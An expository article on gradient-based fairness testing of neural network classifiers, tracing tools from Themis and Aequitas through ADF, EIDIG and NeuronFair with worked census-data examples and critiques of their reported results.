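# Gradient-based fairness testing of neural networks and the search for the neurons behind biased decisions

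## Individual discrimination and how classifiers were tested for it before 2020

Fairness testing is a branch of software testing in which the tester runs a trained classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, on many real or invented inputs and looks for decisions that depend on something they should not, such as a person's race or gender. Since 2020, researchers have used the gradients of neural network classifiers to guide this search, and since 2022 they have also tried to identify the internal units responsible for the decisions it finds.

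Two records show what the tester is after. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, trained a network on US census data to predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The network receives each person as a list of 13 numbers. Two of the lists were:

(4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 41, 39)

(4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 41, 39)

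Two records differ only in their ninth number, gender, which is 1 for male and 0 for female. They match on everything else, including the 41 hours of work a week and the code for country of birth. The network predicted an income above $50,000 for one and below it for the other. Neither record describes a real respondent. A program made both by slightly changing a real record for which the prediction did not depend on gender.

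The formal definition takes an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), a classifier D, and a set P of protected attributes, the features that should not affect the decision. The input x is a discriminatory instance if there is a second input x′ such that

- x and x′ differ in at least one attribute in P,
- they agree in every attribute outside P, and
- D(x) ≠ D(x′).

A model shows individual discrimination if such inputs exist. Both x and x′ range over the whole input domain, which is every combination of permitted values, including those that nobody in the data has. A tester can easily check one input by trying the possible values of the protected attributes and comparing the outputs, without knowing the person's actual income. Changing only gender ignores how gender might have affected the rest of the person's life, a concern that later work took up.

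Individual fairness can also be defined more broadly. The survey *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls the definition above causal fairness and distinguishes it from two related definitions. Fairness through awareness requires similar outcomes for similar people, so someone has to choose a measure of similarity. Counterfactual fairness changes the protected attribute together with every feature it influences, which requires a causal model. The tools before 2020 used the narrower definition, which requires neither a similarity measure nor a causal model.

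Group fairness is a different property, defined by statistics over whole groups. Its simplest form, statistical parity, requires that each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate. Equal opportunity requires equal rates across groups only among people who deserve the favourable decision. Equalized odds also requires equal rates among those who do not deserve it.

A model can pass a test for group fairness and fail one for individual discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose a bank has ten green and ten purple applicants, and half of each group has high savings. One model lends to green applicants with high savings and purple applicants with low savings. It approves half of each group, so statistical parity holds, but changing any applicant's colour reverses the decision, so all 20 are discriminatory instances. Another model lends to anyone with high savings and does not use age.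 It has no discriminatory instances with respect to age, but if eight of ten older applicants and three of ten younger ones have high savings, it approves 80 percent of the older group and 30 percent of the younger group.

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) used similar loan examples and also proved a limit on the second case. When every possible input is counted once, the gap between groups cannot exceed the share of discriminatory instances. This is because each green input can be matched with a purple one that is otherwise identical. If the model approves 23 percent of green inputs and 65 percent of purple ones, it must give the two inputs different decisions in at least 42 percent of the pairs. The older applicants in the example fare better only because older people in that population tend to have more savings.

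Galhotra and colleagues tested a decision tree designed to avoid gender discrimination. On the census data, its approval rates for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing gender alone flipped the decision for 11.27 percent of inputs. The same tree discriminated by race on 38.40 percent of inputs.

### Networks, boundaries and gradients

A feed-forward neural network is a chain of layers made of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. The result is the neuron's activation. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative sums with zero. The first layer holds the input features, the last has one neuron per class, and the predicted class is the one with the largest output. Zhang and colleagues used six-layer networks for census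 and bank records.

Each possible input can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per feature. The network divides this space into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where two classes have equal scores. The two inputs in a discriminatory pair differ only along the protected axes and lie on opposite sides of the boundary. A tester therefore looks for places where changing a protected feature, such as gender, is enough to cross the boundary.

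The input gradient measures how the output changes as each feature changes. Zhang and colleagues give a toy network without activation functions in which the feature x₀ reaches the output y₀ by two routes. The weights are 0.5 and 0.5 along one route, and 1.0 and 0.2 along the other. Multiplying the weights along each route and adding the products gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.45, so raising x₀ by one raises y₀ by 0.45. In a real network, the activation functions make this rate differ from one input to the next. The gradient still takes little computation. Training already uses backpropagation, a pass backwards through the layers that computes the rate at which the error changes with each weight, and the same pass can compute the rates for the input features. This requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, activations and gradients, whereas a black-box tester has only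 the outputs.

Before anyone used input gradients to look for discrimination, security researchers used them to fool image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that differs slightly from one the model classifies correctly and that the model gets wrong, often with high confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe for making them, the fast gradient sign method:

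x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. J is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label, and ∇ₓJ lists the rate at which the loss changes with each feature. The method uses only the sign of each rate, so every feature moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of ε = 0.25 left the digits readable to people but made one network misclassify 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

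Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the success to the combined effect of many small changes. If a model responds roughly linearly to n features with an average weight of size m, moving each feature by ε in the right direction shifts the output by about εmn. With hundreds of pixels, this shift is large even when ε is tiny. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, which suggests one reason random search does badly at finding a decision boundary.

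The linear part of this explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks bend more often along the line from an image to its adversarial version than along a line in a random direction. The method still works, but a gradient is exact only at the point where it is computed. This matters more for tables than for images, because a coded attribute such as occupation can change only by whole units.

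### The recurring datasets

Four collections of records appear again and again in this literature.

| Dataset | Records | What the model predicts | Usual protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (Census Income) | 48,842, of which 32,561 for training | income above $50,000 | age, race, gender |
| German Credit | 1,000 | good or bad credit | age, gender |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | whether a client takes out a term deposit | age |
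| COMPAS | about 7,000 | whether a defendant reoffends | race, gender, age |

Adult comes from the 1994 US census, according to its page in UCI's public dataset archive, and its income threshold has never been adjusted for inflation. German Credit is small, and some studies use only part of it. Galhotra and colleagues drew 600 people from it to balance good and bad credit, and Zhang and colleagues also used 600. The dataset's gender attribute combines gender and marital status. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on it reached 100 percent accuracy, which for credit risk almost certainly means that it had memorised the records. Bank Marketing comes from a Portuguese bank.

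COMPAS is a program that US courts use to score the risk that a defendant will offend again. The dataset comes from the news organisation ProPublica, which collected scores and later records for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Galhotra and colleagues recount that the program wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Equalized odds captures this kind of difference between groups, but the finding doesn't show whether changing the race on a single defendant's file would change the score.

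### Themis, Aequitas and Symbolic Generation

Measuring individual discrimination exactly would require trying every input, which is feasible only for trivial programs. Three black-box tools from 2017 to 2019 offered ways to test for it without trying every input.

Galhotra and colleagues built Themis to estimate how much a program discriminates. The user supplies a description of valid inputs, a confidence level and a tolerable error ε. Themis draws an input at random, tries the other values of the protected attributes, and records whether any of them changes the output. After r draws, p is the share of inputs for which one did. Themis stops once

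z* · √(p(1 − p) / r) < ε

where z* is a constant that depends on the confidence level (about 2.58 for 99 percent). If a tenth of all inputs are discriminatory instances, some 240 draws are enough to pin the share down to within five points. Themis can also look for the sets of attributes against which a program discriminates beyond a chosen threshold. Adding an attribute to a set can only raise the score, so once gender exceeds the threshold there is no need to test gender and race together. This shortcut cut the number of tests for individual discrimination by a factor of 148 on average.

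Random sampling suits this purpose because only a uniform sample gives an unbiased estimate of the share of discriminatory inputs in the whole domain. But it is a poor way to collect many discriminatory instances, which developers might want for retraining the model. If one input in 300 is discriminatory, finding each one takes 300 draws on average.

*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) introduced Aequitas, a tool that collects discriminatory instances in two stages, which most later tools kept. In the global phase, it samples at random, as Themis does, until it has found some discriminatory instances. If one percent of the domain is discriminatory, the chance of finding at least one in 500 draws is above 99 percent. In the local phase, it searches around each instance it found. This phase assumes that models are fairly robust, meaning that a small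 change to an input rarely changes the output, so the neighbours of a discriminatory instance are probably discriminatory too.

Each local step picks one non-protected feature and moves it up or down by one. At first, all features are equally likely to be picked, and so are both directions. When a step lands on another discriminatory instance, the most advanced version of Aequitas raises the probability of choosing that feature and direction again, by 0.001 each time in the experiments. When a step fails, the opposite direction becomes slightly more likely. The next step starts from the altered input. All starting points share one table of probabilities, so the results of searching around one person also affect the search around the next.

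Udeshi and colleagues tried this on six classifiers trained on the census data, with gender as the protected attribute. They measured the success rate, which is the share of generated inputs that were discriminatory instances. One of the classifiers was a support vector machine, which separates classes with the widest possible margin, in a version designed to be fair. The success rate on it rose from 3.45 percent with random sampling to 70.32 percent. On a neural network, it rose from 0.35 to 2.90 percent.

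Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues at IBM Research based Symbolic Generation on symbolic execution, a technique for testing ordinary programs. They described it in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018), and the published version, *Black box fairness testing of machine learning models*, followed in August 2019. They illustrate the technique with a short program that takes inputs x and y. If x + y > 0, the program computes p = x − y; otherwise, it computes p = x + 2y. It returns 1 if p > 0 and 0 if not. Running it on x = 2, y = 3 takes the path where x + y > 0 and x − y ≤ 0. The tester negates the last condition and gives the new pair of conditions to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying them. The solver returns x = 3, y = 2, which takes a new path. Negating the first condition opens up the remaining two paths, so four inputs cover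 the whole program, while random inputs might repeat the same path many times.

A black-box classifier has no visible conditions, so Agarwal and colleagues derive them from an approximation of the classifier. They use LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by generating inputs near the original, recording the model's outputs and fitting a simple model to them, in this case a decision tree. The path an input takes through the tree, such as "age below 30, savings above 500", replaces the path through a program, and each condition has a confidence score.

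The tool starts its search from training records, which it takes in turn from four clusters so that the early ones are varied. When it finds a discriminatory record, it negates one of the record's low-confidence conditions and keeps the others. Such a condition has little influence on the decision, so the new input will probably be discriminatory too. A separate, undirected search negates high-confidence conditions to reach other parts of the input domain.

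Over 12 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, an average of 30.3 percent of the generated inputs were discriminatory, against 6.4 percent for Themis. On Adult, with gender protected, the count was 462 out of 1,000 against a single one for Themis. Nearly all the finds came from the directed search. But every model in the comparison was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and has a flat decision boundary, about the easiest shape there is for a small tree to imitate locally. Agarwal and colleagues presented the method as suitable for deep networks without trying it on one. (The idea of standing decision trees in for the model returned in 2024 with AFT, a tool described in *Approximation guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis* (2024).)

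### What went wrong on deep networks

Zhang and colleagues ran Aequitas and Symbolic Generation on their six-layer networks. They left out Themis because Agarwal and colleagues had already shown it to be much weaker. With gender as the protected attribute on the Adult dataset, 1,000 attempts in the global phase gave Aequitas 37 discriminatory instances to start from and gave Symbolic Generation 54.

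Aequitas was also inefficient in the local phase. With age as the protected attribute, it made 1,000 attempts around each of 101 starting points but produced only 56,955 distinct inputs, 6,045 of them discriminatory. Each additional starting point added fewer new inputs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the shared table of probabilities. In a deep network, the features that matter for one person may hardly matter for another, so a single table cannot fit both. Logistic regression doesn't have this problem because its weights are the same for every input.

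The low success rate that Udeshi and colleagues reported for their own neural network was partly due to the rarity of discriminatory instances in that model. Aequitas still found them about eight times as often as random sampling did. Such rarity makes the search harder for any type of model, and an ordinary support vector machine in the same experiment gave an even lower rate, 1.22 percent.

Symbolic Generation is slow. In 500 seconds it produced between 1,290 and 3,202 distinct inputs, or roughly three to six a second, because each input needs its own LIME explanation and solver calls. On average, 41.5 percent of these inputs were discriminatory, a respectable share. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the local trees approximate a deep network poorly, though they did not measure this. They had to write their own version of the tool because its makers had not released theirs, so the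 timings may partly reflect that version.

Later researchers repeat these complaints. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022) criticizes the solver's heavy computation and the "unguided or semi-guided" search of Themis and Aequitas, *MAFT* (2024) describes all three tools as inefficient on deep networks, and Nasiri (2025), in *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, adds that they generate duplicates. Most of these critics were presenting their own tools, but the criticism fits how the earlier tools work. None of them could determine, with little computation, which features would bring a given input closer to the boundary. The input gradient provides this information in one backward pass, and Zhang and colleagues built their own tool, ADF, around it.

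## Gradient search for discriminatory instances, 2020–2021

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling*, introduced ADF, the Adversarial Discrimination Finder. It keeps the global and local phases of Aequitas but picks its next input using new gradients computed for each input, whereas Aequitas applies one table of probabilities to every record. The longer 2021 article describes the same algorithm for tabular data and adds a version for text.

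Both versions aim to produce as many discriminatory instances as possible. A few would prove that a network discriminates, but Zhang and colleagues wanted enough, from enough parts of the input domain, to retrain it.

### The global phase

ADF starts from real records, which it calls seeds. It first sorts the training data into groups of similar records with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and then takes seeds from the groups in turn, so that the search doesn't begin with 1,000 people of the same kind. According to *MAFT*, the number of groups is four. For each seed x, ADF repeats the following round up to ten times:

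1. **Check the input.** ADF tries every other combination of values for the protected attributes. If one of them changes the decision, x is a discriminatory instance, and ADF stores it and goes on to the next seed.
2. **Choose a partner.** If none of them does, ADF picks the variant x′ for which the network's output differs most from its output for x, that is, the x′ with the largest |O_y(x′) − O_y(x)|, where O_y is the output for class y. The two inputs still have the same predicted class.
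3. **Compute two gradients.** These are g = ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y) at the input and g′ = ∇ₓJ(θ, x′, y) at its partner, with J as the loss.
4. **Choose a direction for each feature.** For a non-protected feature a, the direction is sign(g_a) if g_a and g′_a have the same sign, and 0 if they don't. Protected features get 0.
5. **Move and clip.** ADF adds the direction, times a step size of 1, to x. Clipping then replaces any value outside its permitted range with the nearest permitted one. The partner gets the same change, so the pair still differs only in protected attributes.

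The 2021 article follows one census record through a round, with gender as the protected attribute. Gender has two values in the data, so only one partner is available:

x = (4, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 40, 100)

x′ = (4, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 40, 100)

The network gives both the same prediction. Comparing the signs of the two gradients yields the direction

(0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, −1)

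and adding this to x, then clipping, yields

(4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 41, 39)

This record is the first of the pair in the opening example. Its predicted income depends on gender, so the search stops after one round.

Clipping altered three of the changes in this example. The fifth number was already 0, the lowest value allowed, so the −1 had no effect. The printed direction also has a 1 in the ninth place, gender, where the algorithm should leave a 0, but gender was already at its maximum, so clipping cancelled the change. The last number, country of birth, was 100, which stands for a missing entry. The gradient step would have made it 99, but the codes for actual countries end at 39, so clipping changed the missing entry to country 39.

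A step of one unit thus became a change of 61, and a gradient computed at 100 gives little information about what the network does at 39. This jump may well have done more than the four accompanying unit steps to make the record discriminatory. Country codes also have no natural order, so even an unclipped step only moves a person to the next country in an arbitrary numbering.

### Why the two inputs have to straddle the boundary

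Zhang and colleagues considered running an ordinary adversarial attack, such as the fast gradient sign method, on x alone until it crossed the decision boundary, then checking whether x′ had crossed too. They rejected this simpler plan because x and x′ are often so close together that they cross at the same time.

A linear model makes the problem exact. Suppose a classifier computes the score

s(x) = w·x + b

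and approves an application when the score is positive. The partner x′ differs from x by d units in one protected attribute, whose weight is w_p, so its score is s(x′) = s(x) + w_p·d. Changing the other features by some amount δ adds w·δ to both scores. The gap between them is therefore |w_p·d| whatever δ is, and the pair is discriminatory only while zero lies between the two scores. Apart from choosing a different partner, a search can do nothing to widen the gap. It can only shift both scores together until zero falls inside the band between them.

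Suppose the scores are 1.9 and 1.6. If each step lowers both by 0.5, they are 0.4 and 0.1 after three steps and −0.1 and −0.4 after four. Both applicants have gone from approval to rejection, which would count as a success for an adversarial attack on either one, but the classifier gave them the same decision at every step. With steps of 0.25, the scores are 0.15 and −0.15 after the seventh step, so the pair is discriminatory.

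A step shorter than the band cannot jump over it, but a longer one can, and its chance of landing inside is roughly the band's width divided by the step's length if the starting scores are spread evenly. On a linear score, ADF takes the longest step its unit changes permit. The two gradients agree in sign on every feature, so ADF changes all the non-protected features at once, and the score shifts by the sum of their absolute weights. If 12 non-protected features each had the same weight as gender, a step would be 12 times the width of the gender band and would land inside it about one time in 12.

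The search's path after a jump depends on the label y in the loss, which the 2021 article defines as the seed's true label. If y stays fixed, every further step raises the same loss and moves the pair further from the boundary it has just crossed. If a program uses the currently predicted label instead, the next step exactly undoes the last one, and the search goes back and forth across the band until its ten rounds run out, unless clipping changes the path. When the network misclassifies a seed, raising the loss for the true label makes the network more confident in its mistake and moves the pair away from the boundary from the start. With an accuracy of 88.15 percent, this would affect about one census record in eight.

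Real networks are less regular than this. Their gradients differ between x and x′, so some features drop out of the step. In the census example, only six of the 12 non-protected features received a direction. The gradients also change from one round to the next, so the search rarely retraces its path exactly. But the band still explains why, as Zhang and colleagues note, a step that is too large can miss discriminatory instances and one that is too small makes them hard to reach in the global phase. They set the step to 1 for coded attributes, the smallest change such an attribute allows. A search could still take shorter steps near the boundary by moving one feature at a time.

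### The reason for the sign rule

Zhang and colleagues want the outputs for x and x′ to differ as much as possible after the move. They cannot maximise this difference directly, so they alternate between choosing the best partner for the current input and choosing a step for the current pair, an approach borrowed from the EM algorithm in statistics. They move only features whose gradients agree in sign because the difference between the two gradients "equals 0 on them". They infer that the output difference is probably at a local minimum, so moving those features could enlarge it.

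The linear score is a counterexample. If J is the score itself, which the definition allows, the gradients at x and x′ are identical. Their difference is then zero for every feature, as the argument requires, yet the gap between the two scores can't grow. A rate of change of zero may indicate a minimum, a maximum or, as here, a quantity that doesn't change at all. Gradients that agree in sign also don't have to be equal. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 agree in sign but differ by 0.8.

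ADF does not change features whose gradients for x and x′ have opposite signs, even though these features would be the most useful for widening the gap between the two scores. For example, if raising a feature by one unit raises the score of x by 0.4 and lowers the score of x′ by 0.3, a one-unit step in the right direction widens the gap by 0.7.

The choice of partner sets the width of the band, and the sign rule moves the band towards the boundary by moving both inputs in that direction, at least for steps small enough that the gradient remains accurate. The difference in outputs may even grow along the way, for a reason unrelated to local minima. A classifier usually converts its scores into probabilities with a function that is steepest at the boundary. With the logistic function, the most common choice for two classes, scores of 1.9 and 1.6 become 87.0 and 83.2 percent, which are 3.8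 points apart. Scores of 0.15 and −0.15, which are also 0.3 apart, become 53.7 and 46.3 percent, a difference of about 7.5 points.

So the rule is reasonable even though the argument for it fails. How much it helps is harder to say. The article directly compares attacking a single input with moving a pair on text classifiers, where adding the partner to two existing attacks raised the number of discriminatory texts by 22 and 18 percent on average. This improvement is modest compared with the gains that ADF as a whole made over older tools.

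### The local phase

Once ADF has a discriminatory pair, the aim is reversed. The two inputs now lie on opposite sides of the boundary and should stay there, so the next change should affect the output as little as possible. For each non-protected feature a, ADF adds up the sizes of the two gradients and makes the probability of choosing the feature inversely proportional to the sum:

S_a = |g_a| + |g′_a|

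p_a = (1/S_a) / Σ_b (1/S_b)

The sum in the second line runs over all non-protected features b, and protected features get a probability of zero. ADF draws one feature, moves it up or down by one unit with equal probability, clips the result and checks whether the new input is discriminatory.

The linear pair with scores of 0.15 and −0.15 shows why this works. It remains discriminatory as long as the scores shift by less than 0.15 in either direction. A feature with a weight of 0.02 can change by seven units and leave the pair discriminatory, while a single step in a feature with a weight of 0.4 is enough to end the discrimination. The formula picks the first feature 20 times as often as the second. It includes both gradients because, in a curved network, a change that hardly affects x may still move x′ across the boundary. The formula is undefined for a feature whose gradient is exactly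 zero at both inputs, which can happen in a network with ReLU units, so a program must handle that case separately.

In the census example, hours worked per week has a 0.612 probability of being chosen in the search around the new discriminatory pair, and country of birth has 0.131. None of the other ten non-protected features has more than 0.075. Two of them have only 0.002, so the summed gradient for hours is about 300 times smaller than for those two. ADF draws hours and a downward step, which changes 41 to 40 and produces another discriminatory instance.

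Hours and country of birth take about three-quarters of the draws, so most of the inputs that ADF first tries around this person will be the same person working slightly longer or shorter weeks, or born in a country with a neighbouring code. These all count as separate discriminatory instances. But ADF chose these features because the network makes little use of them at this point, so each extra copy adds little to what the first instance showed. The number of instances from the global phase is a better guide to how widely a network discriminates.

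### ADF against Aequitas and Symbolic Generation

Zhang and colleagues compared the tools on six combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Each tool made 1,000 attempts in the global phase, or 600 on the small German Credit dataset, followed by 1,000 local trials around every discriminatory instance it found. Zhang and colleagues then removed duplicates, so the success rates in the table refer to distinct inputs. Each cell lists Aequitas first and ADF second.

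| Dataset and protected attribute | Instances from the global phase | Distinct inputs, both phases | Discriminatory instances | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, age | 101 / 658 | 56,955 / 491,650 | 6,045 / 256,980 | 10.6% / 52.3% |
| Adult, race | 95 / 456 | 54,734 / 344,162 | 4,737 / 139,179 | 8.7% / 40.4% |
| Adult, gender | 37 / 334 | 32,148 / 259,227 | 2,930 / 47,644 | 9.1% / 18.4% |
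| Bank Marketing, age | 43 / 872 | 32,870 / 700,285 | 8,949 / 364,758 | 27.2% / 52.1% |
| German Credit, age | 175 / 594 | 99,560 / 398,209 | 38,479 / 233,664 | 38.6% / 58.7% |
| German Credit, gender | 47 / 451 | 33,137 / 312,919 | 4,996 / 73,497 | 15.1% / 23.5% |

The average success rate was 40.89 percent for ADF and 18.22 percent for Aequitas. ADF also found about 25 times as many discriminatory instances as Aequitas, the figure given in the 2020 paper's abstract. This figure is the average of six ratios, which range from 6 for age on German Credit to 43 for age on Adult.

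The factor of 25 partly reflects the design of the experiment. Each instance found in the global phase becomes the starting point for another 1,000 local trials, so a tool that finds more instances in the global phase also searches for longer in the local phase. On Adult with gender, ADF had 334 starting points and made about 334,000 local trials, against 37,000 for Aequitas. It found 16 times as many discriminatory instances as Aequitas, but less than twice as many per starting point (143 against 79). On Bank Marketing, ADF had 20 times as many starting points and found twice as many instances per starting point. Its local phase made more of a difference on Adult with age or race, where it found about six times as many instances per starting point as Aequitas.

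ADF does better in the global phase because Aequitas samples at random there. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues drew random inputs to the same networks and estimated that 3.14 percent of instances for Adult were discriminatory with gender and 10.88 percent with age. Aequitas found 37 and 101 in 1,000 attempts, about what chance would produce, while ADF found 334 and 658. However, each ADF attempt takes more computation, with up to ten rounds that each compute two gradients and check all the protected values again.

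Running time includes this extra work. To generate 1,000 discriminatory instances on Adult with gender, ADF needed 79 seconds, Aequitas 158 and Symbolic Generation 2,128. Averaged over the six combinations, ADF took 49 percent as long as Aequitas and 15 percent as long as Symbolic Generation. Its speed advantage over Aequitas at 1,000 instances is thus about a factor of two, far less than a factor of 25. The advantage is probably larger for a tester who wants 100,000 instances, because Aequitas added fewer new inputs with each further starting point, while ADF's totals rose steadily in the same experiment.

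To compare only the local phases, Zhang and colleagues gave all three tools the same starting instances and had each generate 1,000 inputs around every one. On Adult with gender, ADF generated 321 discriminatory inputs, Symbolic Generation 210 and Aequitas 189. On average, ADF found 153 percent more than Aequitas and 32 percent more than Symbolic Generation. This is the clearest evidence that gradients computed for each input guide the local search better than one shared table does, because the tools didn't differ in the number or quality of their starting points.

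Symbolic Generation mixes its global and local searches, so Zhang and colleagues compared it with ADF overall by running each for 500 seconds. On the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute, ADF generated 22,977 distinct inputs, including 4,164 discriminatory ones, while Symbolic Generation generated 1,482, including 280 discriminatory ones. Across all six combinations of dataset and protected attribute, ADF generated on average 6.6 times as many inputs and 6.5 times as many discriminatory instances.

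ADF's average success rate was 42.8 percent and Symbolic Generation's was 41.5 percent, but Symbolic Generation had the slightly higher rate in five of the six combinations. ADF's average was higher only because of German Credit with age, where it reached 68.0 percent against 57.2, and the network there is the one with 100 percent accuracy on 600 records. Zhang and colleagues present the averages as another advantage of ADF, consistent with their suspicion about Symbolic Generation's local decision trees. But ADF did better within a fixed time because it was faster, and its inputs were no more likely to be discriminatory. The comparison from shared starting points, in which ADF led on all six combinations, better supports their suspicion about the trees.

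ADF and Aequitas both found more discriminatory instances for age than for gender on the same dataset. The networks may rely more on age. Based on the linear model, another reason may be that age has several coded values, so a tester can pick the partner with the widest band, while gender offers only one partner.

### EIDIG: cheaper gradients and memory of earlier steps

*Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, July 2021) introduced a second white-box tool, EIDIG. It keeps ADF's two phases but changes which gradient it computes, how often it does so, and what it does with earlier gradients. *MAFT*, whose tool uses the same algorithm except that it estimates the gradient, describes the update rules in detail.

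ADF computes the gradient of the loss. EIDIG computes the gradient of F, the network's confidence in the class it currently predicts, which saves the backward pass through the loss function. The direction of the search hardly depends on this choice. For the usual cross-entropy loss, J = −log F, the two gradients are related by

∇J = −∇F / F

Since F is positive, the signs are all reversed, so lowering the confidence moves each feature the same way as raising the loss. The local phase also uses the sizes of the gradients. There, the division by F changes how much weight x and x′ each have in the sum, so the probabilities can shift somewhat. The benefit of using the confidence instead of the loss is therefore mostly shorter computing time. Because EIDIG uses the predicted class instead of the true one, it also pushes a misclassified seed towards the boundary rather than away from it.

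The global phase adds momentum, a technique from the training of neural networks that combines the current gradient with a fading record of earlier ones. EIDIG keeps one such record for the input, m, and one for the partner, m′. Both start at zero for each seed, and every round updates them as follows:

m ← 0.5·m + ∇F(x)

m′ ← 0.5·m′ + ∇F(x′)

For each non-protected feature a, the direction is −sign(m_a) if m_a and m′_a have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. The sign is negative because the step is meant to lower the confidence. EIDIG then moves x by one unit in each chosen direction and clips the result, as ADF does.

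If the gradient for a feature is 0.4 in one round and −0.1 in the next, a search without momentum would move the feature down and then back up. With momentum, the second value of m_a is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the feature keeps moving down if the partner's record is also positive. Momentum should help where the output is bumpy and a single gradient is a poor guide to the wider slope. *MAFT* describes its purpose as steadier updates and escape from local minima and maxima.

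On a linear score, momentum does not help a search that jumps over the band. The gradient always has the same size, so the accumulated past gradients never reach twice that size, and half of them cannot outweigh a new gradient pointing the other way. The search therefore jumps back at the next step, as it would without momentum. Any gain from momentum must come from the curvature of real networks.

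The local phase saves time by computing gradients less often. Each local step changes one feature by one unit, so the gradients before and after it are usually similar. EIDIG therefore finds the partner, computes both gradients and works out the feature probabilities once, then reuses the probabilities for up to five steps. If a step fails to produce a discriminatory instance, EIDIG resets the input and the probabilities and starts counting again. Computing two gradients at every step would require 2,000 gradient computations over 1,000 local trials, while EIDIG needs at most 400. Total running time falls by a smaller proportion because EIDIG still has to check after every step whether the new input is discriminatory.

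On average, EIDIG generated 19.11 percent more discriminatory instances than the best earlier method and was 121.49 percent faster, or about 2.2 times as fast. Since EIDIG computes a fifth as many gradients as ADF, the speed-up suggests that computing gradients took up a large part of ADF's running time. The 2021 article on ADF concluded that this time was negligible, because ADF generated inputs about as quickly as Aequitas, which uses no gradients. Aequitas probably spends its time on other things.

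*MAFT* reports a new test of EIDIG and ADF on 14 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with three runs each. The percentages it gives for its own tool against each of the two imply that EIDIG ran about twice as fast as ADF, close to the original result, but found only about 2 percent more discriminatory instances. A t-test showed no statistically significant difference in the numbers found.

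In a smaller experiment in the same paper, with 100 seeds and 100 local trials around each instance found, EIDIG's success rate was slightly lower than ADF's. *MAFT* attributes this to the outdated gradients in the local phase, and credits momentum with letting EIDIG explore more of the input domain. Both explanations fit how EIDIG works, but they are inferred from its overall results. If they are right, reusing gradients provides most of the speed-up but slightly reduces accuracy per input, and momentum roughly makes up for that loss. The *MAFT* tool was built on EIDIG, so there was no reason to understate EIDIG's advantage. The repeated speed-up is therefore a good reason to choose EIDIG over ADF, but the 19 percent gain in instances is a weak one.

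## Biased neurons as a guide to the search, 2022

ADF and EIDIG, which compute gradients from the network's output, can show that a network discriminates but cannot identify the layers or neurons involved. *NeuronFair* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), presented at a software engineering conference in May 2022, first identifies the neurons that react most strongly to a change in the protected attribute. It then searches for discriminatory instances using gradients computed from those neurons.

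Zheng and colleagues developed the method after feeding a network pairs of inputs that differed only in the protected attribute. They observed that the neurons whose activations changed most were largely the same from one pair to the next. They named these "biased neurons" and concluded that the neurons cause the discrimination. This causal claim needs its own evidence, and the paper provides much less for it than for the claim that the neurons are useful for guiding a search.

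### Activation differences and the most biased layer

The criterion for a biased neuron is its activation difference. For neuron k and N pairs of ordinary records, this is

z_k = (1/N) · Σᵢ |f_k(xᵢ) − f_k(xᵢ′)|

where f_k is the neuron's activation and xᵢ′ is xᵢ with the protected attribute changed. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1.3 for a man and 0.3 for the otherwise identical woman, and 0.2 and 0.8 for a second such pair. The differences are 1.0 and 0.6, so z_k is 0.8. Without the absolute value, the two would partly cancel out.

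NeuronFair then applies the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which squeezes any positive number into the range from 0 to 1. Small values hardly change, while large ones level off just below 1. For an invented layer of five neurons, the results might be:

| Neuron | Activation difference | After tanh | Share of neurons above this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.050 | 80% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.197 | 60% |
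| C | 0.40 | 0.380 | 40% |
| D | 0.80 | 0.664 | 20% |
| E | 1.50 | 0.905 | 0% |

The next step is to plot the share of neurons above each threshold, with thresholds spaced 0.005 apart. In this layer, the curve starts at 100 percent, falls to 80 percent at 0.050 and 60 percent at 0.197, and reaches zero at 0.905. Zheng and colleagues call the area under the curve the AUC (a different quantity from the AUC that measures a classifier's accuracy) and use it to measure how biased a layer is. For this layer, the AUC is 0.44.

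The area under the curve is the average of the scaled differences. Each of the five neurons raises the curve by one fifth between zero and the neuron's own value, so the total area is (0.050 + 0.197 + 0.380 + 0.664 + 0.905) / 5 = 0.44. NeuronFair computes this average for every layer and selects the layer with the highest average. In the network for Adult with gender as the protected attribute, this was the second hidden layer, with an AUC of 0.7513.

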